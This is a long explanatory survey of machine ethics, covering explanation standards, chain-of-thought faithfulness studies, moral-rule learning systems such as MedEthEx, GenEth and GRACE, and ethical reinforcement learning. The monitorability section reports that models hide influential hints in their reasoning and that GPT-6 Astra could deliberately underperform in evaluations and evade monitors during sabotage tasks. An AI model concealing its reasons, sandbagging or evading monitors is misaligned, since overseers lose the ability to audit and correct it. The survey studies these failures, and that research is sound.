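Langley wants machines to have what he calls justified agency, the ability to follow society's norms and explain their activities in terms of those norms. For example, a driver taking a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital may run red lights and drive on the pavement, and afterwards explain that saving a life mattered more than obeying traffic laws. Langley hypothesizes that a program that can explain its choices and follow norms can justify those choices without any further mechanism. He suggests testing this in simulated city driving by adding and removing each ability.

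The definition takes society's norms as given, so a hospital program that followed a bad custom and cited it accurately would arguably satisfy it. GRACE has a similar problem. Jahn and colleagues describe inferences from reasons as explicit justifications, but the trace of the chatbot doing nothing was also an inference from reasons. They accept that the quality of the rules depends on the quality of the moral advisor's feedback, and they plan to study how good the resulting justifications are. Until they do, it is safer to treat a trace as an explanation and ask separately whether its rules are good.

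### The dispute over stories made up afterwards

Many programs cannot produce a trace because nobody can read how they decide. A second program can supply a plausible account of the decision afterwards, but Langley rejects such accounts. In his view, a reasonable explanation must give genuine insight into why the agent acted, which excludes opaque policies learned from large training sets. Taken strictly, this requirement would rule out most current language models as moral advisers.

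Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2023), in *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents*, are more permissive. They arrange systems on a loose ladder, in order of how hard they are to build. At the bottom is the black box, followed by the black box with explanations added afterwards. Next comes algorithmic transparency, a formal understanding of how the system learns. At the top is decomposability, which for moral decisions means an intuitive, step-by-step explanation of each major one. How high a system must climb depends on what it is for:

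| System | Proposed minimum |
|---|---|
| Black box that people are to trust | Explanations or sequences of decisions that stay consistent across important groups of people |
| Single-purpose system | Guarantees about its behaviour, as logical rules or probabilistic limits |
| General-purpose system | The same guarantees, plus explanations produced during processing or a step-by-step account for the particular task |
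| System with several kinds of stakeholder | Strong guarantees, plus explanations in both algorithmic and textual form |

Systems that can do more must meet a higher minimum. By this standard, a program that only recommends capacity assessments could need only guarantees about when it recommends them, while a chatbot that discusses anything with anyone would need much more. Vijayaraghavan and Badea say that the field is young and that the general rules they propose rest on limited evidence. The minimum for black boxes looks too weak, because a program that always gives the same false reason to every group of patients would still be consistent.

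Human advisers may be no better at explaining their choices accurately. Vijayaraghavan and Badea mention Jonathan Haidt's theory that people often make moral judgments from quick emotional reactions and rationalize them later. If he is right, a surgeon's account of her own decision may also be made up afterwards. Langley concedes that people's reports of their reasons are seldom perfect. But a hospital has other ways to check a surgeon, including colleagues who have watched her work for years, and she does not advise ten thousand patients at once, as a system could.

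Akrout and Steinbauer (2020), in *Machine Ethics*, look for a middle position between the two. They agree that the explanations current tools produce play no part in the decision. They propose adding the explanations to the training data and retraining the system, so that its later choices depend on them. They compare this to telling a child "don't do that because you may hurt someone" instead of just "don't do that". They report no experiment, and the retrained system might learn to produce the explanation alongside the action without basing the action on it.

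A justification that does not reflect the program's actual reasons should probably be allowed only as an argument for the user to weigh. A surgeon can judge such an argument on its merits, provided the screen does not present it as the program's reason. An investigator who wants to know why the program advised badly, or what it will do next, needs the actual reasons.

### Language models that leave out what moved them

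A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer. In 2023, Vijayaraghavan and Badea hoped it could give ordinary users intuitive explanations. It looks like a trace, but the model generates it as text, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that the text matches what determined the answer.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic planted hints in multiple-choice questions to test whether a model's chain of thought mentioned a hint that had influenced its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more, the models disclosed this less than 2 per cent of the time.

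DeepSeek-R1 did better in other tests. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that it described a cue's influence 59 per cent of the time, against 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions, without artificially planted cues. One sign was that a model argued for the same answer to two questions that should have opposite answers. Models trained to reason did better there too, though not perfectly.

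Young repeated the hint experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential only if the model changed its answer to the one the hint suggested. This happened in 10,276 cases with the five hints that consisted of added text. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, decided that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size hardly predicted it. A second method searched for telltale words and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The two methods often disagreed:

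| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgment | Acknowledged, by word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question list this as the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| This answer came from unauthorized access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

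The gap for the professor arose because the word search accepted any mention of him, whereas Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on him. The models apparently mentioned him nearly every time but often presented their conclusion as if they had reached it independently. A moral adviser in a hospital will regularly face similar pressure to defer to an expert, because the notes it reads will often record the consultant's opinion.

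DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in this study, far above the 39 per cent in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgment, and that the model may have changed. Reports of a model's faithfulness score should therefore include the method used to measure it. All the experiments with planted cues used exam questions, and a model's explanations might be more or less faithful for moral dilemmas.

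A clinician may see only the final answer, never the chain of thought. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both texts for words related to a hint in 10,506 cases where a model had given the wrong answer that the hint suggested. In 55.4 per cent of cases, such words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. They appeared in both texts in 32.4 per cent and in neither in 11.8 per cent. None of the 819 answers from GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint. The method is crude, because words on its list such as "evaluation" and "consistent" can appear in a long chain of thought for other reasons. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that the final answer is a poor guide to a model's reasons.

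### Monitorability and GPT-6 Astra

Developers often ask whether a chain of thought is monitorable, which is a less demanding question than whether it is faithful. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) defines monitorability as whether a monitor, usually another program, can detect a specified behaviour from the reasoning. Reasoning may omit a good deal and still reveal the behaviour. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measured whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. The frontier models of the time did well. Emmons and colleagues warn that these measurements do not replace tests on models that are trying to evade a monitor.

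A fair score should not penalize a monitor for failing to blame a hint that made no difference. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses this formula:

Score = min( E[Z | X = 1, Y = 1] / R, 1 )

X = 1 means the researchers planted the hint, Y = 1 means the model passed the test, and Z = 1 means the monitor attributed the result to the hint. R is the minimum share of passes due to the hint. If a model passes 40 times in 100 without the hint and 80 times in 100 with it, at least half of the 80 passes are due to the hint, so R = 0.5. A monitor that attributes 30 of those 80 passes to the hint has a rate of 0.375 and scores 0.375/0.5 = 0.75.

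OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI's testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides coded reasoning in ordinary-looking text. The model card called the drop in monitorability "substantial" and found it at most output lengths, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

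OpenAI stresses that most of these findings come from tests in which the model was told to evade monitors, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but if the monitors relied on the model's reasoning, Astra could also have received fewer flags because it put less incriminating material there. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought.

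Future models may write out less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly before producing any text. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might take the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. A hospital that relied on written reasoning to check its decision-support system could then lose that check in a routine upgrade.

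### Changing the fact that the explanation cites

A tester can check an explanation without trusting the written reasoning. Suppose a language model recommends the emergency call and explains that the patient said he would hurt himself. The tester replaces "will hurt myself" with "will meet my sister", leaves the rest of the message unchanged, and runs the model again. If it still recommends the call, the stated reason probably didn't cause the original recommendation.

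Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the tester should run each version more than once, perhaps twenty times. If the model recommends the call 19 times for the original message and twice for the one about his sister, the cited fact strongly affects the recommendation. The tester should then change facts that the explanation didn't cite. If replacing "park" with "kitchen" cuts the recommendations from 19 to 6, the explanation has left out an important fact.

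*Walk the Talk?* (2025) turns this idea into a measurement. For each concept in a question, it compares the actual effect of changing the concept on the answer with the effect implied by the model's explanations. An explanation is faithful to the extent that the two sets of effects agree. Akrout and Steinbauer had proposed a simpler, related test for self-driving cars, in which a licensing body would keep the camera image fixed and vary only the context.

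The test can mislead when either of two facts is reason enough for the choice. If the patient writes both that he will hurt himself and that he has already swallowed some pills, removing one fact doesn't change TherapAI's call, because the other still supports it. The tester must remove both together. The test can also mislead when an objection was outweighed. Making the location non-sensitive doesn't change the call, because the foreseeable harm already outweighed privacy. To check whether privacy counted, the tester should remove the foreseeable harm and see whether the chatbot goes back to protecting the location.

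Changing a fact in a case also changes its wording, so a different answer may be a response to the words. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) warns that a model component that shifts a moral answer may be responding to moral content, to norms of any kind, including etiquette, or just to a cue word. A tester can separate some of these possibilities by keeping the fact and changing the words ("nobody will need to wait up for me"), or by keeping the words and changing the fact ("I always hurt myself on that climbing frame"). The tester should also keep the tone the same, because *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that models treated a narrator's self-criticism as honest disclosure and adjusted the blame, while self-justification tended to backfire.

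*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) attributes a deeper objection to Parcalabescu and Frank, which is that tests like this measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works inside. A model could pass on every version the tester thought of and still follow a rule other than the one it states. The test is therefore better at exposing a false explanation than at proving a true one. It is still very useful to a hospital, which can run it on any adviser, including one whose developer reveals nothing about how it works.

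Systems with written rules need the test too. TherapAI's rules depend on three yes-or-no labels, so an engineer can switch each one on and off and check all eight combinations. The trace is faithful from the labels to the permitted kinds of action, because the program did what the trace records. But the trace begins with the label "harm is foreseeable" and doesn't show why the moral module applied it. The trace would look the same if the module had applied the label because of the patient's diagnosis and ignored what he wrote. Young describes a similar limit in a method where a language model translates a question into computer code, which then produces the answer. People can inspect the code's steps, but the method doesn't extend to open-ended questions that can't easily be translated into code.

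The tester therefore has to change the patient's message as well as the labels. She can vary his spelling, his age or the diagnosis in his file, and see whether "harm is foreseeable" appears and disappears when it should. She also has to examine what happens after the rules have run, because when they permit both the call and silence, the trace shows why the call was allowed but not why the neural decision module chose it.

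## Learning moral rules from judged cases

TherapAI acquired its harm rule because an overseer objected to one of its actions. Philosophers have long reasoned in a similar way, moving back and forth between verdicts on particular cases and a general principle until the two fit. John Rawls made this method famous as reflective equilibrium. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) wanted a program to do part of this work. Ross's list of prima facie duties includes no procedure for settling conflicts between them. Ross told people to use their intuition, but Anderson and colleagues object that this lets people rationalize doing whatever they feel like.

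### MedEthEx and the refused treatment

The MedEthEx program handles a single dilemma, in which a health worker has recommended a treatment and a competent adult patient has refused it. The health worker can accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind, but cannot force the treatment.

An ethicist scores both options on three duties. The scores for preventing harm and for improving the patient's quality of life run from −2 to +2. Trying again always scores −1 on respect for autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the health worker believes it is fully autonomous and +1 if she doesn't. A refusal is fully autonomous only if the patient understands his situation, nobody is pressuring him, and his choice isn't distorted by pain, medication or irrational fear.

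The program then subtracts the wrong option's scores from the right option's. In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs. Accepting scores (−2, −2, +2) and trying again scores (+2, +2, −1). Accepting is right, so the differences are (−4, −4, +3). MedEthEx learned from this case and three others:

| What the patient refuses, and why | Right option | Preventing harm | Quality of life | Autonomy |
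|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, on religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| A drug that would only ease a virus's symptoms, because of false rumours | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, apparently because of depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

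No weighted sum of these numbers, with a sensible weight for each duty, reproduces the verdicts. Call the weights *h* for preventing harm, *q* for quality of life and *a* for autonomy. The antibiotic case requires 3*a* > 4*h* + 4*q*. The chemotherapy case requires 2*h* + 2*q* > 2*a*, so *h* + *q* > *a*. Together they give 3*a* > 4*a*, which is impossible if autonomy has a positive weight.

Anderson and colleagues therefore used inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that searches for logical rules. The rules it finds, together with any background knowledge, must imply every positive example and no negative one. Here a positive example is a pair of options in the right order, such as "accepting is preferable to trying again" for the antibiotic, and the negative example is the same pair reversed. From four verdicts and their reversals, MedEthEx learned that one option is preferable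 to another if the differences between them meet at least one of these conditions:

- autonomy ≥ 3
- preventing harm ≥ −1, quality of life ≥ −3 and autonomy ≥ −1
- preventing harm ≥ 1 and autonomy ≥ −2
- quality of life ≥ 3 and autonomy ≥ −2

Under this rule, the health worker should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would allow any harm or sacrifice a large benefit. Otherwise she should accept it. This fits Ross's view that the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to do good, since a small harm justifies challenging the refusal but losing a small benefit doesn't.

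In the case of the woman who refuses to have her gangrenous foot amputated, the surgeon should try again to persuade her if fever or the sedative is affecting her decision, because trying again then scores (+4, +4, −2) relative to accepting her refusal. If the refusal is fully autonomous, accepting gains one more point on autonomy, which raises its advantage there from 2 to 3, and the surgeon should accept. MedEthEx converts the user's answers to a set of questions into scores, but the outcome in this case depends on the surgeon's own judgment of how autonomous the refusal is.

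The dilemma has 18 possible combinations of scores: three levels of harm, three of benefit, and a refusal that either is or isn't fully autonomous. Anderson and colleagues report that four training cases were enough to cover the other 14, and they take this as support for their approach. The small number of combinations explains most of this result. If an option never becomes worse when the duties favour it more strongly, the four verdicts already settle 12 of the 14 cases. For example, if the health worker must accept a fully autonomous refusal when the patient's life is at stake, she must also accept one when less is at stake, so the antibiotic verdict alone settles eight other cases. The remaining two of the 14 are refusals that aren't fully autonomous, where accepting would allow some harm but sacrifice no benefit. MedEthEx chose "try again" for both, which is plausible, but two cases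 are weak evidence that it can generalize. People had already done the harder work of deciding that these three duties matter and designing a scale that separates fully autonomous refusals from the rest.

The rule can also give contradictory results in dilemmas unlike those it was learned from. Suppose one option prevents some harm, the other greatly improves the patient's life, and the two respect autonomy equally. The differences in harm, quality of life and autonomy are (+2, −4, 0) for the first option and (−2, +4, 0) for the second. The first set meets the rule's condition on harm and the second meets its condition on quality of life, so each option is preferable to the other. This cannot happen when a patient refuses treatment, because the duties concerning harm and quality of life then both favour trying again or are neutral. Anderson and colleagues planned to try the rule on other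 dilemmas involving the same duties, where it would need to be corrected with more cases.

### GenEth and the missing feature

MedEthEx received its duties and scales in advance. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, dropped that requirement. GenEth begins without any duties and builds them up in conversation with an ethicist:

1. The ethicist describes a dilemma with two possible actions, then enters a case. She names the morally relevant features, says how strongly each is present in each action, and says which action is right.
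2. GenEth infers a duty for each feature. If the right action has more of the feature, the duty is to maximize it; otherwise the duty is to minimize it. The ethicist can reject the inference.
3. GenEth computes the differences between the two actions and adds the reversed pair as a negative example.
4. It starts from a rule so general that every action counts as preferable to every other, with the lower limit on each duty at its minimum. It raises these limits until the rule excludes every negative example.
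5. If the higher limits also exclude a right verdict, GenEth adds an alternative set of limits and raises those. It stops when the sets together cover every right verdict and no reversed one.

One of its dilemmas is whether a car should take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the car should leave him in control. The differences for avoiding a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy are (0, 0, +2), and the reversed pair is (0, 0, −2). The limits start at (−2, −2, −2), and raising the autonomy limit to −1 is enough to exclude the reversed pair.

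In the second case, the driver drifts in and out of his lane for no visible reason, and the car should take over. The differences are (0, +2, −2), which the existing limit on autonomy would exclude. GenEth ends up with two sets of limits, (−2, −1, −1) and (−2, +1, −2), and an action is preferable if it meets either, so staying in lane can now outweigh the driver's autonomy.

These limits are deliberately loose, so the rule covers cases that nobody has judged. Anderson and Anderson call its verdicts on such cases provisional. After six driving cases, which added duties about speeding and imminent harm, the rule had five alternative sets of limits. It also had the same flaw as the MedEthEx rule. If a driver swerves out of his lane to avoid a child, the rule makes steering him back preferable to leaving him alone, because that keeps the car in its lane, but it also makes leaving him alone preferable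 to steering him back, because that protects the child. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases don't cover everything such a car might do, and they expect more cases to refine the rule.

GenEth has practical advantages over most machine learning. It needs few examples, which matters because ethicists agree on relatively few cases. Each set of limits can also be traced to the cases it was learned from. A system using the rule could show a surgeon which earlier case supports its advice, and she could check whether that patient resembled hers.

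GenEth also detects when two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts. In *GENETH*, an earlier paper on the tool, Anderson and Anderson describe a program that reminds patients to take their medicine and must decide whether to notify someone when they don't. One patient declines a drug that would make him slightly more comfortable, and the ethicist's verdict is not to notify. GenEth first infers a duty to *minimize* benefit, because the right action brought less of it. The ethicist rejects this and explains that staying silent respects the patient's autonomy. Another patient declines a drug that would make debilitating symptoms vanish, and the verdict is to notify. Both cases have the same scores, so GenEth prompts the ethicist for a difference, and the ethicist widens the scale for benefit from one point to two.

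A third patient, offered the small benefit, doesn't respond to the reminder. His scores match those of the man who declined, but someone needs to know that he isn't responding. A finer scale wouldn't distinguish the two cases, so the ethicist names a missing feature, interaction with the patient, and GenEth adds a duty to maximize it.

GenEth could detect this problem only because the ethicist had judged both patients. Without a verdict on the silent patient, the program would have treated his silence as a refusal without alerting anyone. The remedy also has a weakness, because an ethicist can remove almost any contradiction by naming some difference between the cases. If a hospital's staff gave opposite verdicts on an insured patient and an uninsured one, adding "insured" as a feature would make the verdicts consistent. GenEth cannot detect this prejudice, though anyone who read the resulting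 rule would see it.

### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson used GenEth in four domains: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. To test the rules it learned, they asked five ethicists 28 questions from these domains and compared their answers with GenEth's. They call this an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to compare a machine's answers with a person's.

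The five ethicists gave the same answer as GenEth 123 times out of 140, or 88 per cent. One of them had worked on the project and matched GenEth on all 28 questions. The other four, who had not, differed on 3, 3, 4 and 7 questions, so their agreement was 85 per cent. Random answers would match about half the time, since each dilemma offers two actions. All five ethicists gave GenEth's answer on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11.

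However, 60 per cent of the questions were cases that GenEth had learned from. It was bound to repeat the verdicts it had received on those, so agreement shows that other ethicists share the project's verdicts but doesn't show that the rule extends to new cases. Only about 11 questions were new, spread over four domains. The test also compared only verdicts, so it doesn't show whether GenEth and the ethicists had the same reasons. The method depends on the assumption that ethicists agree about many simple cases, and the result does support this. The ethicists disagreed most about refused treatment, the dilemma for which Anderson and colleagues had built MedEthEx.

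### Learning one verdict at a time

Once a system is in use, verdicts on its behaviour arrive one by one, and each may upset the current rule. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, used an incremental form of inductive logic programming to teach a customer-service chatbot which replies are unethical. A trainer types in a customer's request, a reply and a verdict on the reply. Their example has six verdicts:

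| The chatbot's reply | Verdict | Replies the rule then condemns |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a product a healthy way to lose weight, without evidence | Unethical | All replies |
| Has supporting evidence | Acceptable | Those without evidence |
| Exploits emotions and spreads a false belief | Unethical | No change |
| Exploits emotions but spreads no false belief | Acceptable | Those without evidence, and those that spread a false belief |
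| Does neither | Acceptable | No change |
| Does both | Unethical | Those without evidence, and those that both spread a false belief and exploit emotions |

The first rule was far too broad, and the second verdict corrected it. The last change is harder to justify. None of the six replies spread a false belief without exploiting emotions, so no verdict required the program to narrow the rule. Yet the final rule no longer covers a calm, misleading reply if the chatbot can cite some evidence for it. The chatbot's starting rule against incorrect answers would apply to many such replies, but not to one that misleads with true statements. A learned rule can therefore depend on how the program searches as well as on what its advisors think. Dyoub and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary and had not yet tested the chatbot in a real chat.

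*Towards practical ethics for AI*, a more recent review article by Dyoub, Lisi and colleagues, suggests that moral norms might emerge from experience, through ethical reasoning about particular situations. It argues that if there were clear rules to follow, AI would long ago have shown how to avoid unethical practices. In the chatbot example, though, the system learned only the rule. People had chosen the features that could appear in it, such as "exploits emotions", and had supplied every verdict.

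### The verdict that gave TherapAI its harm rule

In GRACE, a moral advisor returns nothing if an action was acceptable. If it wasn't, she returns (*a*, φ, *P*), where *a* is the wrong act, φ is the kind of action she expected instead, and *P* is the reason.

When TherapAI did nothing about the patient who threatened to hurt himself in the park, the advisor's feedback was (do nothing, report the risk, harm was foreseeable). Jahn and colleagues describe how the moral module processes it:

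1. The module checks which kinds of action it had permitted. It had permitted only "protect the location", so the mistake lay in its own rules. If "protect the location" had been what the advisor wanted and the chatbot had disclosed it anyway, the fault would have lain with the decision module and the guard.
2. The module looks for a rule that says "if harm *X* is foreseeable, report *X*". It has none, so it adds one.
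3. It ranks the new rule above every rule that the message had triggered, which in this case was only the privacy rule.

The advisor's reason greatly reduces the searching GRACE has to do. A program given only the verdict that TherapAI should have reported the risk couldn't tell whether the patient's threat, his depression or the park had made the difference. GenEth would need more cases, but GRACE gets the answer from the advisor. The drawback is that one verdict about a man threatening to hurt himself now applies to every foreseeable harm and every piece of private information.

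Suppose another patient tells TherapAI in confidence that he will get drunk on Saturday and feel terrible on Sunday. The chatbot reports what he said because harm is foreseeable. The advisor objects that the chatbot should have protected the information because it was sensitive. The privacy rule already exists, so the module only has to rank it above the rules the message triggered, including the harm rule. But the harm rule already outranks the privacy rule, and a strict ordering cannot place each above the other.

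This is more serious than a verdict that only shows that a rule is too broad, as in the customer-service example. Jahn and colleagues' update adds rules and priorities but removes none. An engineer could delete the older priority, but TherapAI might then stay silent about the man in the park again. She could instead replace "harm" with "serious harm" in the rule. This is like adding a missing feature in GenEth, and the moral module would then have to distinguish serious harm from other harm in patients' messages.

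### Following precedent

Jahn and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty, *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning*, to support learning from case-based feedback. The paper models its approach on the common law, in which a court must respect earlier decisions but may treat a new case differently if it differs in a relevant way.

In this approach, a judged case records the facts that favoured each side, the outcome, and the reason for it. The verdict ranks sets of facts instead of whole rules. If an advisor decides for one side because of the facts in *R*, and the facts in *G* favoured the other side, then

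*G* < *R*

The same ranking holds after removing facts from *G*, adding facts that favour the winning side to *R*, or both. A collection of verdicts is inconsistent if it ranks one set both above and below another. An advisor may decide a new case as she likes, as long as her verdict introduces no inconsistency.

The verdict on the man in the park gives {private} < {harm}. If a later patient's case has exactly those facts, an advisor must again favour reporting. The case of the man who plans to get drunk includes the further fact that the harm is minor. The first verdict doesn't settle how {private, minor} compares with {harm}, so the advisor is free to protect his secret. If she gives both privacy and the minor harm as her reason, she adds {harm} < {private, minor}, which is consistent with the first verdict. If she gives privacy alone, she adds {harm} < {private}, which contradicts it.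 The program can then ask her to state her reason more fully or to reconsider.

The case of the patient who begs TherapAI not to intervene is also a new combination, {private, wish} against {harm}, so the precedent doesn't bind the advisor either. This solves a problem with GRACE, which ranks whole rules, so that several weaker reasons can never combine to defeat a stronger one. It also means the program will refer many more cases to people, because any new fact on the losing side can make a precedent no longer binding.

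Requiring consistency with past verdicts also makes past mistakes harder to correct. If the first advisor had approved of TherapAI's silence about the man in the park, later advisors would have had to find a relevant difference between him and the next patient or overrule the precedent. No two patients are identical, so a determined advisor can nearly always find some difference, as the insurance example with GenEth showed.

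### When advisors disagree

MedEthEx can learn a rule only to the extent that experts agree on the cases. Its verdicts came from the intuitions of two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and of the project's ethicist. Anderson and Anderson argue that machines shouldn't make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. They say GenEth can at least show the source of a disagreement, because its users have to state whether they see different features in a case, see the same features to different degrees, or weigh the features differently. They also consider attaching a level of certainty to parts of a rule, perhaps based on the size of the majority that supports them.

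Their restriction is sensible for a machine that acts alone, but it would make an adviser much less useful, because a surgeon is most likely to want advice on the cases that divide ethicists. She could still benefit from a program that explained the disagreement without choosing a side.

Voting doesn't reliably produce a usable rule. Suppose three advisors rank TherapAI's rules. Amira puts harm first, then the patient's wish, then privacy. Ben puts the wish first, then privacy, then harm. Chloe puts privacy first, then harm, then the wish. Each ranking is coherent, but two of the three place harm above the wish, two place the wish above privacy, and two place privacy above harm. If the moral module adopted the majority's view on each pair, its priorities would be circular.

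Advisors can also agree on a verdict but disagree about the reason. Two psychiatrists might both say that TherapAI should have reported the man in the park, one because harm was foreseeable and the other because depression had impaired his capacity to decide. GRACE would build a different rule from each reason. The two rules would conflict for a patient who is clearly competent and in danger, since only the first would require a report. A committee that advises GRACE therefore has to agree on why the chatbot was wrong, or the rule GRACE learns will depend on whose reason was entered in the form.

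## Learning moral behaviour by trial and reward

A moral advisor who corrects TherapAI has to say what it should have done and why, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a number, the reward, after each action. Researchers who want a program to behave morally usually change the reward. Of the papers that Vishwanath and colleagues reviewed, 22 modified the reward and 8 modified the policy.

### How heavily to weigh ethics

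A delivery robot that earns reward only for deliveries will learn any shortcut that saves time, whoever is standing in the way. Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues add a second reward for ethical conduct:

total reward = task reward + *w* × ethical reward

Under the ethical reward, the robot loses a point whenever it breaks a norm and gains something for praiseworthy acts. A policy counts as ethical if it never breaks a norm and earns as much for praiseworthy acts as any policy could. The weight *w* must be large enough that no gain on the task can make up for falling short of this standard.

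Suppose a shortcut earns 10 for the task but breaks one norm, while a clean route earns 7 and breaks none. If *w* is the weight on each violation, the shortcut's total is 10 − *w*, so the clean route is better only if *w* is greater than 3. At exactly 3 the two routes tie, and the robot might learn either. Adding a third route that earned 12 with two violations would not change this threshold, because 12 − 2*w* falls below 7 once *w* exceeds 2.5. Rare violations need a larger weight to deter them. If the shortcut broke the norm only one time in ten, its average total would be 10 − 0.1*w*, and *w* would have to exceed 30.

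*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) restates the general result, which Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues proved in 2021. If at least one ethical policy exists, there is a weight at which every policy that maximizes the total reward is ethical and does the task as well as an ethical policy can. To find the smallest such weight, their algorithm finds the policies that are best at some positive weight, then takes the two with the highest ethical scores. The threshold is the weight at which those two have equal total rewards. In the example, the two are the clean route and the shortcut that always breaks the norm, so the threshold is 3.

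The condition that an ethical policy exists excludes true dilemmas. Suppose a suicidal patient begs TherapAI not to intervene. If TherapAI must break a duty whatever it does, no policy is ethical in this sense, and the theorem doesn't apply.

Baum and colleagues object that these methods assume the moral quality of an action can be quantified, and that they give no explicit justification for the agent's actions. Quantification becomes a problem as soon as the ethical reward covers more than one duty. If the agent loses a point for pushing someone into a river and gains one for pulling someone out, the designer has decided, perhaps without noticing, that pulling someone out makes up for pushing someone in.

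Later work makes some of these choices more visible. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (2026), extend the method to several values at once. In their example, a self-driving car learns different behaviour depending on how safety, comfort and achievement are ranked. Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) use a program that keeps a range of possible weights, rather than fixing them in advance, and adjusts the range interactively to people's preferences. They tried it in a delivery task and an emergency task. Both methods still need someone to supply the ranking or the preferences.

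### What an average hides

Suppose two robots do equally well at a task, but one breaks a norm once in each of ten episodes (complete runs of the task), while the other breaks it ten times in one episode and never in the other nine. A weighted sum gives them the same average score. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, argue that this is the wrong way to count ethical harm, because good conduct in one episode does nothing for whoever suffered in another.

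Let **G** be an episode's totals for the task and for ethics, *u* a function that combines them into one number, and E an average over episodes. A designer can maximize either of these:

*u*(E[**G**])  or  E[*u*(**G**)]

A designer can average the results of all episodes and then score the average with *u*, which lets good episodes offset bad ones, or score each episode with *u* before averaging. If *u* is a weighted sum, the two methods always give the same result, so no choice of weights can prevent the offsetting. Singh and colleagues therefore used a function that stops counting an episode's task reward once its violations exceed a budget.

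They tested this in Craftax, a survival game. In one of its three dilemmas, killing a harmless creature for food counts as a violation, although the agent could grow plants instead. An agent without ethical training killed at least one creature in 95 per cent of episodes. Three of the trained agents had similar task scores but differed in their worst episodes:

| Training method | Average task score | Episodes with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst tenth of episodes |
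|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of one killing in each episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Weight adjusted automatically to limit average killings | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed weight | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The fixed weight in this comparison was the lightest of five that Singh and colleagues tried. The heaviest weights brought killings close to zero and lowered the task score by roughly 16 per cent, about as much as the other strict methods did. The result therefore does not count against using a weight heavy enough to rule out violations. It matters when a designer tolerates a few violations, or sets the weight too low by mistake and checks only the average. The study used one game and three training runs per setting, and it is still under review.

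A hospital should want the figures for the worst episodes. An adviser that wrongly overrides one in every thousand patient refusals has a very low average violation rate, but that average won't show whether most of the patients affected are deaf or speak little English.

### Rescue and delivery on a simulated bridge

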